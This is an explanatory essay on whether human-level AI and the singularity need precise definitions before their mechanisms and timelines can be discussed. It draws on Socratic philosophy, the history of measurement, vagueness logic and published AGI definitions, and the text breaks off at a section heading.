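# Does human-level AI need a precise definition before its mechanisms and timelines can be discussed?

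## What are human-level AI and the singularity, and who says they are too vague to discuss?

Human-level AI means a machine that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. People dispute how wide the range must be, which humans the machine must match, and now also whether such a machine already exists. The technological singularity is a related but looser idea of a point at which technical progress, driven by machines, becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Scientists have speculated about both since the mid-twentieth century.

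Their claims are of roughly three kinds. Some concern mechanisms, for instance that a machine able to design machines would go on to design better ones. Others concern dates, such as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. The rest are claims that a particular system, or some future test result, shows that general machine intelligence is feasible or has arrived. In *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that among the most common objections he and his colleagues heard to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "AGI is ill-defined, so you can't really say much about it."

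### Narrow and general

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of this vocabulary, gives the example of a computer that can only play backgammon. General intelligence is harder to define. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to popularise the term AGI, often describes it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. Many people add the ability to apply what one has learned in one field to another. A backgammon program with that ability could learn an unfamiliar card game from its rules, and later learn to keep accounts.

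Combining many narrow skills does not obviously produce general intelligence. Muehlhauser imagined a team combining many of the best narrow programs into a "Kludge AI" that would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. He admitted that individual people have a rather similar profile. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and the Kludge AI might show a similar pattern, since more hardware would improve its performance on many tasks at once. He still did not consider it generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily be able to handle more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary settings, or transfer what it learned.

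AGI is AI that can handle many different kinds of task, including new ones. The essay on the term's history credits Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, with coining the term in 2002. But METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security. That definition was based on whether machines could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations. According to METR, the term now commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

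AGI is very close to human-level AI, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. A machine that could do the jobs of a bookkeeper, a chemist and a translator about as well as the people who now hold them would be human-level AI in the ordinary sense. Muehlhauser treated the terms as interchangeable in MIRI's 2013 *What is Intelligence?*, but had come to write "AGI" almost exclusively because many AI researchers objected to "human-level" and accepted a contrast between narrow and general AI.

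The term "human-level" is awkward partly because real systems have jagged capabilities. They are far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others, and the pattern does not follow what people find easy or hard. *agi (disambiguation)* gives the example that AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". Calculators are jagged too, but people were not tempted to ask what level of intelligence they had reached.

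### Three meanings of "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a tribute to John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about how ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity". Most describe some kind of speeding up, but one places the singularity at the inflexion point of a growth curve, where progress begins to slow down. In another, progress reaches infinity in finite time, which Sandberg says few if any people think plausible.

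Sandberg sorts most of the nine into three groups, which match the three schools of thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had described in an essay for the institute (2007). Yudkowsky's version is useful because he gives each school both a modest core claim and a strong one.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, is the best-known advocate of *accelerating change*, the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. In Sandberg's account of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the more capable methods from one stage of progress help create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the exponent itself starts to grow. When a method reaches its limits, a new one takes over and the curve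 continues. The strong version of the idea is that these curves are smooth enough to predict dates, and Kurzweil uses them to put the singularity in 2045.

Nothing on Kurzweil's curve is a singularity in the mathematician's sense, and this has caused trouble. Take a simple model of the kind Sandberg reviews, in which knowledge X grows according to

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ (phi) expresses how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, and X is very large after a while but finite at every date. Only if φ is greater than 1 does X run off to infinity at some particular moment. Kurzweil's exponential with a growing exponent is faster than the first case and still never reaches infinity. Sandberg complains that people have nevertheless taken the word to imply a mathematical singularity and dismissed the whole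 idea as unphysical. Even where a model does blow up, he argues, it may fit the growth that comes before the blow-up perfectly well; the infinity marks the place where the model stops applying.

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who launched the term in its present sense in 1993, meant something else by it, *a limit to prediction*. Once there are minds greater than ours, the future they make will be different in kind, and in the strong form of the claim we cannot foresee it at all. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The limit applies to what comes after the singularity, and Vinge was willing to date the event itself. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would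 be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates, and described the event as our creating or becoming beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

The oldest worked-out version of the singularity is the *intelligence explosion*. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky defends, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This does not require a smooth curve of progress or fast progress beforehand.

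The three core claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast conflicts with Vinge's limit, because it predicts what superhuman minds will do, and with the explosion, because progress should run much faster than the old trend once such minds exist. Yudkowsky found it annoying when writers blended the schools into what he called "Singularity paste". Sandberg adds further distinctions. A singularity may be local, meaning the sudden rise of one system or small group, or it may involve the whole economy, and it may unfold at the speed of computers or at that of ordinary history. He notes that some critics have concluded it would be better to drop the word.

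### The objection and the people who made it

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed researchers questions about AI and its risks and published their answers on the forum LessWrong. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves the questions and the covering letter, in which Kruel said he wanted to gauge what academics thought. In the early rounds, he first asked researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming no catastrophe halted progress.

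Some people answered the question. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, gave 2032, 2052 and 2072, and called his answers wild guesses. Others rejected the question, and Muehlhauser later quoted three of them in order to disagree, since he thought a rough definition was good enough to begin with. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American association for AI, replied that the question was not answerable, because he did not accept the common notion of human-level intelligence "as meaningful". William Uther, another AI scientist, wrote of human-level AGI, "I do not think this term is well defined". Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh did not think that the concept was "well formed". These remarks come from emails, so we shouldn't expect a worked-out theory of meaning from them, but all three men had reasons, and the reasons overlap.

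Hayes argued that intelligence, unlike sea level, cannot be measured on a single scale. Artificial systems had for years been superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, so he thought it better to call them non-human. Uther also complained that the question treated intelligence as one quantity, when machines already played chess better than the best humans but no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. Bundy has since made the same case at more length, using the philosopher Aaron Sloman's picture of a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems occupy points unlike those of any animal. All three described the jagged profile long before the phrase became common.

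People who agree on that much can still have different complaints, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

The most radical complaint is that the term has no meaning, so statements using it are neither true nor false. "Machines will reach human level by 2050" would then be like "this tune is taller than that one", which is grammatical but gives us nothing to find out. Hayes and Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, come closest to saying this. Bentley told Kruel that "human-level intelligence" was a largely meaningless phrase, since in one sense every living thing has it, having evolved for just as long and solved the problems of its own niche. If they are right, claims about mechanisms are affected too, because an argument that begins "once a machine reaches human level, it will..." rests on a meaningless premise. Hayes did not hold this view throughout,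 however. He allowed that if the phrase meant an accurate copy of a human being, the answer was "never". And when Kruel asked how likely a human-level machine was to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within five years, he answered zero, which is hard to reconcile with the term having no meaning.

A milder complaint is that the term has a meaning but *no measure*, so we may understand what someone means by it and still be unable to tell when it has happened. This is the natural reading of Uther's "well defined". He asked whether Kruel meant a robot that, after twenty years of the training a human gets, would be as smart as a twenty-year-old human, and if so, whether he meant the robot before or after the training. The two readings put the same event two decades apart. An unnamed recipient wrote that human-level AI was already here by some measures and still far in the future by others.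 The lack of a measure affects dates most, because a forecast of an event that nobody could recognise can't be scored or compared with another. It also affects demonstrations, since no result counts as a pass. It seems to affect mechanisms less, because one can argue about whether a process would reinforce itself without knowing when it would reach a particular threshold.

Several people supplied their own measures. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, changed Kruel's question to when AI would perform around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do, and gave 2030, 2050 and 2100. Kruel later dropped "human-level" and asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Pei Wang, who builds general-purpose AI systems, and J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist and author, gave dates in response to that wording. Paul Cohen of the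 University of Arizona still did not, and wrote that he wished the answer were simple. In his latest set of questions, Kruel added "or better, perhaps unevenly" after "as good as humans", which allows for AI that is stronger in some areas than in others.

The most common complaint now is that the terms have no shared meaning. Each speaker may have a definite meaning in mind, perhaps even a test for it, but the meanings differ, so people talk past one another. When Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked the journalist Will Heaven what AGI means, he began with "I have no idea" and said that the term means many different things to different people and has shifted over the last few years. He then offered a definition to get the conversation going. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes some experts arguing that AGI is decades away while others argue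 that somebody has already achieved it. Sandberg and Yudkowsky had documented the same problem with the singularity years earlier. A critic who shows that some exponential trend must flatten has an argument against Kurzweil's version but hardly any against Good's.

If this is the problem, each speaker's claim about a mechanism can stand once the speaker has said which mechanism it is. But anything that requires several people to be talking about the same event becomes unreliable, such as averaging the dates many experts predict. A public demonstration is the hardest case because it is meant to settle a question for an audience, and two people in that audience can agree about everything the machine did and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

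## Must a thing be defined before it can be studied?

The researchers who declined to answer Kruel's question were relying, knowingly or not, on a principle about 2,400 years old. It comes from the Plato dialogues in which Socrates asks people to define words they have been using confidently.

### The argument for defining first

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. A labourer had killed a family servant, so the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens for advice. The labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro is sure it is pious, and when Socrates asks him what piety is, he answers that it is doing what he is doing now.

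Socrates replies that he asked for the one feature that makes all pious acts pious, not for two or three examples, because he wants a standard he can measure any act against. He points out that people can settle a disagreement about numbers by calculating and one about weight by using scales, but they quarrel about justice and piety because they have no similar method.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates makes the same demand about a general question. Meno asks whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he cannot know, because he does not know what virtue is, just as someone who had no idea who Meno was could not say whether Meno was rich. Meno then describes one virtue for men, another for women, and others for children and the old. Socrates says he asked for one virtue and got a swarm of them. He wants to know what all virtues have in common, just as someone might ask what makes different kinds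 of bees all bees.

Applied to human-level AI, the argument goes like this:

1. If you do not know what a thing is, you cannot know whether any particular case is an instance of it.
2. If you do not know what a thing is, you cannot know anything of substance about it, such as how it comes about.
3. To know what a thing is, you must be able to give a general definition of it.
4. Nobody can give a general definition of human-level AI.
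5. So nobody can know whether a given machine has reached human level, or anything of substance about machines that do.

In *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Wolfsdorf (2004) attributes versions of premises 1 and 2 to Socrates, who applies them only to virtue and its parts. If they also hold for machines, then without a definition of human-level AI we cannot know that a demonstration of it has succeeded (premise 1), or know its mechanisms or when it will arrive (premise 2).

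### Geach's reply and the defence of Socrates

In a 1966 paper on the *Euthyphro*, the philosopher Peter Geach called this way of thinking the Socratic fallacy. He pointed out that people can know a great deal and still be unable to define the words they use to state it. A child knows that her dog is alive and a stone is not, though she could not define life. Geach also objected to Socrates' refusal of examples, since a few examples can sometimes explain a term better than a formal definition. Burnyeat's *Examples in epistemology* shows how the refusal follows from the demand for a definition. If you cannot be sure of any example until you have the definition, you have no reliable examples to derive it from. Meno asks how anyone could look for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognise it on finding it.

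However, Geach's reply came with a condition that matters for human-level AI. If people broadly agree about which things a term applies to, they can look for a criterion that fits those things, and if they agree on a criterion, they can use it to judge examples. If they agree on neither, Geach thought the discussion futile, because they cannot know whether they mean the same thing by the word.

Scholars have defended Socrates in several ways. Some point out that he uses examples. In the *Laches* he grants that soldiers who hold their place in the line are brave, and asks what they share with other brave people. On this reading, he thinks we need a definition only for disputed cases, such as a son prosecuting his father. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith say that judging cases in general, as an expert does, requires a definition, but that an ordinary person may know some cases without one.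 J. H. Lesher takes Socrates' question "how do you know?" at face value, so that a definition would be one way of knowing and there may be others.

Wolfsdorf argues that these readings do not fit the texts. In the *Hippias Major*, an imagined critic asks Socrates how he can tell whether a speech is beautiful when he does not know what beauty is, and whether he is better off alive than dead in such ignorance. The critic is insulting Socrates rather than asking about other ways of knowing. The critic is also Socrates himself, who would have no reason to be angry if he thought he could judge ordinary cases without that knowledge. Wolfsdorf is probably right about what Plato meant, but the weaker principle is still more plausible, and a modern objector can adopt it.

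Burnyeat defends Socrates by separating belief from knowledge. We can have beliefs about examples and base a discussion on them. But these beliefs, even when true, are not knowledge until a definition justifies them, and a definition may overturn them. In the *Laches*, the general Nicias defines courage as knowing what to fear. When someone objects that this excludes many animals and people whom everyone considers brave, he denies that they are brave. On Burnyeat's account, Socrates even meets Geach's condition, because each speaker brings his own definition and examples, and Socrates checks whether they are consistent. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) likewise treats the principle as an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge.

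Under both defences, the objection to human-level AI applies to fewer claims. If we need a definition only for disputed cases, the objection mainly affects claims that a particular machine has reached human level. If we need one only for knowledge, the objection does not apply to someone who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, since that person is stating a belief and admits to being unsure.

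### What sort of definition?

Someone who says "define your terms" may want any of several kinds of definition, some of which can be given much earlier than others. In *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, Swartz (1997) distinguishes seven kinds, including stipulative, theoretical and operational definitions.

A *stipulative* definition gives a word a new meaning, regardless of what it meant before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Anyone can stipulate a definition at the start of an inquiry, as Nilsson did when he changed Kruel's question to one about 80% of human jobs. A stipulation clarifies what the speaker is talking about but provides no information about the world.

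An *operational* definition names a test or measurement and says what result counts. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had to devise new ways of measuring pressure because his experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed. In 1927 he wrote that we mean by a concept nothing more than a set of operations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he even held that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts. Scientists may use one word for both because the two methods agree wherever both can be applied. Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard the doctrine as extreme, but one can want a test for a concept without believing that the test captures its whole meaning.

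A *theoretical* definition gives the nature of a thing according to our best theory of it, such as the definition of water as H₂O. Nobody could have defined water this way before chemistry, because the definition is one of chemistry's results. It would be odd to require such a definition before study can begin.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described another procedure, *explication*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as replacing a more or less inexact concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful in further work and, where those requirements leave a choice, simple. The similarity can be quite loose. In set theory, for example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition preserves the one property they need, that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members are equal and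 their second members are equal. Mathematicians accept it even though it also has consequences that are not part of the ordinary idea of a pair.

Carnap valued exactness highly, but De Benedetto (2023) quotes him as saying that we should first make the inexact concept as clear as possible "by informal explanations and examples". Uther asked for that kind of clarification when he wanted to know whether Kruel meant the robot before or after its twenty years of training. The question was reasonable, and Kruel could have answered it in a sentence. An objector who won't discuss human-level AI until someone has a theory of intelligence is asking for much more.

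### Cases where precision came late

Muehlhauser replied to Hayes, Uther and Bundy in his essay on intelligence for MIRI. He agreed that precise definitions are important but argued that they usually arrive late. He quoted Bertrand Russell, who said that we cannot start with anything precise and have to achieve precision as we go along. The physicist Milan Ćirković gave the example of number, which mathematicians properly defined only after they developed axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century, several thousand years after people began to count. The philosopher Daniel Dennett refused to define his terms at the outset because it would be premature. He compared his method to that of a sculptor who roughs out a block of marble and gradually approaches the final surface.

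Muehlhauser also cited W. W. Sawyer on the square root of −1, which mathematicians used for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant. This example is weaker than it looks because "human-level" has no equivalent of the exact rules for calculating with such numbers that Rafael Bombelli published in 1572. With those rules, two people who disagreed about what the symbol stood for could still get the same answer.

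The self-driving car is a closer parallel to human-level AI. People have used the phrase loosely since the 1930s, and Muehlhauser described several vehicles that might qualify. One was a modified 1955 Studebaker that detected obstacles with sound waves and braked by itself, but could take only turns that someone had programmed in advance. In 1995, Navlab drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. In 2005, several robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course given only the route's coordinates. By 2013, Google's car had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but still had trouble with snow and difficult merges. Engineers made this progress without settling which car was the first self-driving one.

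They did have precise measures of accident rates, speeds, how often a car got stuck and how much of the time it ran unassisted, as Muehlhauser acknowledged in a note. They could see that each measure was improving, although nobody knew how much any one of them would contribute in the long run. So the example supports working without an exact definition of the overall goal, but not without any exact definitions.

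Some evidence also suggests that early definitions can mislead. Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, as Muehlhauser recalled in his essay on AGI for MIRI. They added that there might be a trick to it, as the wheel is a trick for doing the work of a leg. I. J. Good thought as late as 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. By a test based on either statement, human-level AI would have arrived, or nearly arrived, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Muehlhauser preferred an employment test, but expected to replace his working definition within twenty years.

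The history of temperature shows in more detail how a concept can become exact. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang starts with the sensations of hot and cold. Seventeenth-century experimenters built thermoscopes, devices without a numbered scale that showed when something grew warmer. Thermoscopes agreed with sensation well enough that people trusted them and then used them to correct sensation. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the thermoscope reading is the same. Experimenters could now check whether water always boils at the same temperature. The boiling temperature varied more than they had hoped, so they had to specify the conditions before using it as a fixed point.

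To put numbers between the fixed points, they needed a fluid that expands evenly as it warms, but they couldn't tell whether mercury did so without already having a correct thermometer. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault got round this by testing which kind of thermometer gave readings that agreed with one another when he varied its construction. Air thermometers did best. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to develop a theoretical definition of temperature in 1848, based on how heat engines work. Chang calls the process epistemic iteration. At each stage, scientists use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which can then correct the first. This is a fairly good answer to Meno's question about how we can recognise what we are looking for.

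Postponing a definition does not guarantee success, however. In 1990 Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed to study consciousness without defining it precisely. They thought everyone had a rough idea of what it was, and that a formal definition would probably be misleading or too narrow until scientists understood the problem better. They concentrated on visual awareness, where researchers could compare brain activity when a person reports seeing something and when the person does not. Their proposal helped make the subject respectable in neuroscience. But in 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would identify a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded.

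Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, compares AGI with life. Biologists have no crisp definition of life, yet they study viruses, which lie on the boundary, and make new organisms that combine lifelike and non-lifelike features. But biologists do agree that dogs and oak trees are alive, so they would have plenty of living things to study even if they ignored viruses.

### Results that needed a definition first

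Alan Turing needed a precise definition of computation to prove his most famous result. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a definite method of deciding whether any given statement in the standard language of logic is valid. Mathematicians had used definite methods since antiquity without needing to say exactly what one was, because anyone who claims that a method exists can produce it and let others try it. In 1936 Turing proved that the method Hilbert and Ackermann wanted does not exist, which required him to reason about every possible method, including those nobody had thought of.

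He began with a person calculating on squared paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can be in only finitely many states of mind, and can take in only a few squares at a time. Turing turned these limits into the definition of a simple abstract machine, and argued that such machines can carry out any definite method of calculation. In the form that textbooks now use, the central proof has four steps:

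1. Suppose there is a machine H that, given a description of any machine and its input, always reports correctly whether that machine will eventually stop.
2. Then we can build a machine D. Given a description of a machine M, D uses H to find out whether M would stop if it received its own description as input. If M would stop, D runs for ever. If M would run for ever, D stops.
3. Now give D its own description. By its construction, D stops if it runs for ever and runs for ever if it stops.
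4. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Turing used a result of this kind to show that no machine can decide validity. Building D makes sense only because a "method" has become an exact object that we can describe in full and give to another machine as input. But Turing still had to argue informally that his machines capture everything people mean by a definite method, so the exact definition depended on a good understanding of the vague idea.

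Albert Einstein's definition of simultaneity in 1905 exposed an assumption people had made without one, that two events are simultaneous either for everybody or for nobody. Newton had declined to define time, space, place and motion because everybody knew what they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can see directly that two events in the same place happen together, but that this does not settle what it means for distant events to do so. One procedure is to send light from both events to the point midway between them and see whether it arrives at the same moment. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a stretch of railway, and an observer standing at the midpoint sees the two flashes together. A passenger who, by that observer's reckoning, was level with the observer when the lightning struck is travelling towards one flash and away from the other, and so sees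 one first. By the same procedure, the passenger concludes that the strikes were not simultaneous, and neither of them is mistaken.

Bridgman thought physicists should have been examining their measurements all along, and that Einstein's revolution would then have been unnecessary. This seems too harsh on Newton, whose undefined concept of time served physicists well for two centuries at ordinary speeds. When Bridgman complained that general relativity did not meet his standard, Einstein replied that a physical theory does not need an operational test for each of its assertions.

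Turing needed precision to prove a negative claim about all possible methods. Einstein needed it because ordinary usage of an old word didn't settle how it applied in a new domain. Both situations occur in arguments about AI. Someone who says that no machine could ever reach human level is claiming something about all possible machines, and probably needs an exact concept more than someone who expects a machine to get there. Hayes, who answered zero, needed a definition at least as much as Kruel did.

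Bridgman's warning about new domains applies to tests. A person who does well in a law exam can usually also follow a conversation and remember what a client said yesterday, so the exam needs to test only a few abilities. We cannot assume that a machine that passes the exam has those other abilities too. A test that works well as a rough measure of people may therefore need a much more careful definition for machines.

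### Can humans serve as the sample?

People could agree that there were three sheep in a field, or that fire was hotter than snow, long before anyone had defined number or temperature. When Muehlhauser wrote in 2013, there was no machine that everyone agreed had human-level intelligence, so humans were the only agreed examples. By Geach's condition, the discussion therefore needed either a shared criterion, which it did not have, or a way to proceed with only humans as examples.

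The self-driving car suggests that people can sometimes study a thing before defining it. In the 1930s there were no self-driving cars, but there were human drivers, and people understood that the machine should do what a driver does. But driving is one activity with a fairly clear purpose, while human intelligence covers thousands of activities, and people differ greatly in which ones they can do.

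The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how a sample can fix what a word refers to before anyone can define it. In Kripke's example, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description identifies the man, but it is not what the name means, since he could have lived without killing anyone. Words for natural kinds can work similarly. People pointed at what was in rivers and lakes and used "water" for that and anything of the same kind, so they were referring to H₂O centuries before anyone knew water's chemical composition.

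Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He argued that XYZ would not be water, because it is not the same kind of stuff as our samples. So this method needs a sample and a relation that determines what counts as the same. Sometimes the samples are not all the same kind of stuff. People applied the word "jade" to what turned out to be two different minerals, and went on using it for both.

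If humans are the sample for human-level intelligence, we have to decide what a machine must share with them. Muehlhauser preferred to judge intelligence by performance, because what usually matters is whether a machine can replace workers or improve its own abilities. If a machine instead had to share the inner workings of human thought, one that did every human job by quite different means would be like XYZ, a convincing imitation of the real thing. Few people who discuss human-level AI want this result.

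If human-level AI is instead defined as matching human performance, we must choose which tasks and which people to use for the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of defining a foot as the present length of a certain rod, which works because the rod has one length. People are a less suitable standard because they have many abilities, and no two people have the same ones to the same degree.

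"Human-level" could mean the human amount of some underlying quantity, if people and machines share one. Psychologists infer such a quantity in people, which they call *g*, from the correlations between scores on different mental tests. But it would be unwise to assume that it extends to machines. As Goertzel points out, psychologists still dispute what IQ tests measure, and animal psychologists have no clear way to settle whether cats are smarter than dogs.

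Comparison with humans still provides some clear cases. A machine at least as good as people in every major respect would surely count as human-level. Goertzel calls this "human-capable" AI, because he expects such a machine to be far better than people in some respects. A pocket calculator clearly does not count. These cases at least partly meet Geach's condition, though the systems in between are disputed.

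### Reasoning with a term that stays disputed

Perhaps nobody will ever settle the cases in between. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, with art and democracy among his examples. Such a concept names something people value. The valued thing has several parts, which people can weigh differently, and it can change unpredictably. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs. Gallie added that the rival uses should descend from an original example whose authority all sides accept, and that competition between them should help keep its achievement alive or develop it further. He thought these disputes were genuine because every side can give respectable reasons, even though no argument will end them.

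Human-level AI fits much of this description. A company gains prestige if people agree that it has built AGI, and people weigh conversation, scientific work and physical skill differently. It fits Gallie's idea of an original example less well, because humans are the only candidate and it is a stretch to treat them as an achievement that rival AI researchers are trying to carry on. If the concept really is contested in his sense, people would wait forever for an agreed definition. A group could still stipulate a definition for its own work, but others would have no reason to accept that it captured the true meaning of the term.

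The logician Kit Fine developed a way to reason with vague terms in a 1975 paper, *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. A *precisification* is one acceptable way of making a vague term exact. For "tall", we might draw the line at 180 centimetres or at 181, but not at 100, since that would count some people as tall who clearly are not. Fine's method, *supervaluation*, asks what happens to a statement under all the acceptable precisifications:

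- If it comes out true on every one, it is true.
- If it comes out false on every one, it is false.
- If it comes out true on some and false on others, it is unsettled.

We can try this with three simplified definitions of human-level AI. Under the conversation definition, a machine qualifies if it can pass for a human in half an hour of free conversation. Under the desk-work definition, it must do every desk job as well as a typical worker. Under the all-work definition, it must do every paid job that well, including physical ones.

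| Statement | Conversation | Desk work | All work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI did not exist in 1990. | True | True | True | True |
| A program that can only play backgammon is human-level AI. | False | False | False | False |
| A human-level AI must be able to handle physical objects. | False | False | True | Unsettled |

We can therefore say that the statement about 1990 is true and the one about backgammon is false without choosing a definition, but we have to say which definition we mean before we can judge the statement about physical objects.

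Dates work the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that machines first met the conversation definition in 2025, the desk-work definition in 2035 and the all-work definition in 2055. It would be true that human-level AI arrived by 2060 and false that it arrived by 2020. Whether it arrived by 2040 would be unsettled, even if everyone knew exactly what every machine could do.

The method also preserves logical connections between statements. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, "it is red" and "it is orange" may both be unsettled, but "it is both red and orange all over" is false, because no acceptable way of drawing the line puts the patch on both sides. Similarly, "if a machine reaches human level, it will speed up AI research" can be true even while people disagree about what human level is, but only if it holds under each definition separately. It might fail if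 human level only means passing for human in conversation, because a machine that could do only that might not speed up research.

One awkward consequence of Fine's approach is that "there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall" comes out true, because every precisification of "tall" draws a line somewhere, even though no particular height is the one. The approach also leaves open who decides which precisifications are acceptable. If we accepted Bentley's remark that every living thing has human-level intelligence in one sense, and extended it to machines that solve the problems of their own niche, the backgammon program might qualify and the second row of the table would become unsettled. If Hayes was right that the term has no meaning, it has no acceptable precisifications and the method can't be applied. Supervaluation therefore helps people who have several definitions and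 cannot agree on one, but it won't persuade someone who thinks every definition on the list defines something else.

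## What definitions of human-level AI exist, and do they agree about the same system?

Published definitions of human-level AI measure different things, including conversation, paid work, the ability to learn, and scores on mental tests. We can see how much this matters by applying them all to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer models have overtaken it, but researchers have published results for it that are relevant to several definitions.

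### Conversation and paid work

Like Hayes and Bentley, Turing disliked vague questions about machine intelligence. In 1950 he called the question "can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and proposed a game to replace it. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, describes the original, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden people, a woman and a man pretending to be her, and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The five minutes of questioning and 70% rate of correct identification that people often quote as the pass mark come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

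Machines now do well at some versions of the Turing test. In experiments by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. With the best instructions the researchers tried for GPT-4, judges took it for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

The same text can pass with one judge and fail with another. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people short stories about things like deception and irony, each followed by one answer from a person and one from GPT-5. On a scale where 0 is guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to pick the human one. When GPT-5 acted as judge, it scored about 2 on both tasks, and its choices tracked punctuation and typing errors. Unlike in Turing's game, the judges could not ask questions,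 so the study doesn't show how GPT-5 would do in a real conversation.

Nilsson proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's game with an *employment test*. A program passes if it could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs it could do measures its progress. Muehlhauser, in his essay on AGI for MIRI, suggested running the test with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. He admitted this was a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass them all. The test compares one machine with a whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than "human-level" suggests.

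OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition resembles Nilsson's test, but "most" makes it easier to meet, while "outperform" and "highly autonomous" make it harder. It also leaves open whether economically valuable work includes physical work such as plumbing. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which they take as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind.

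### Learning and success at goals

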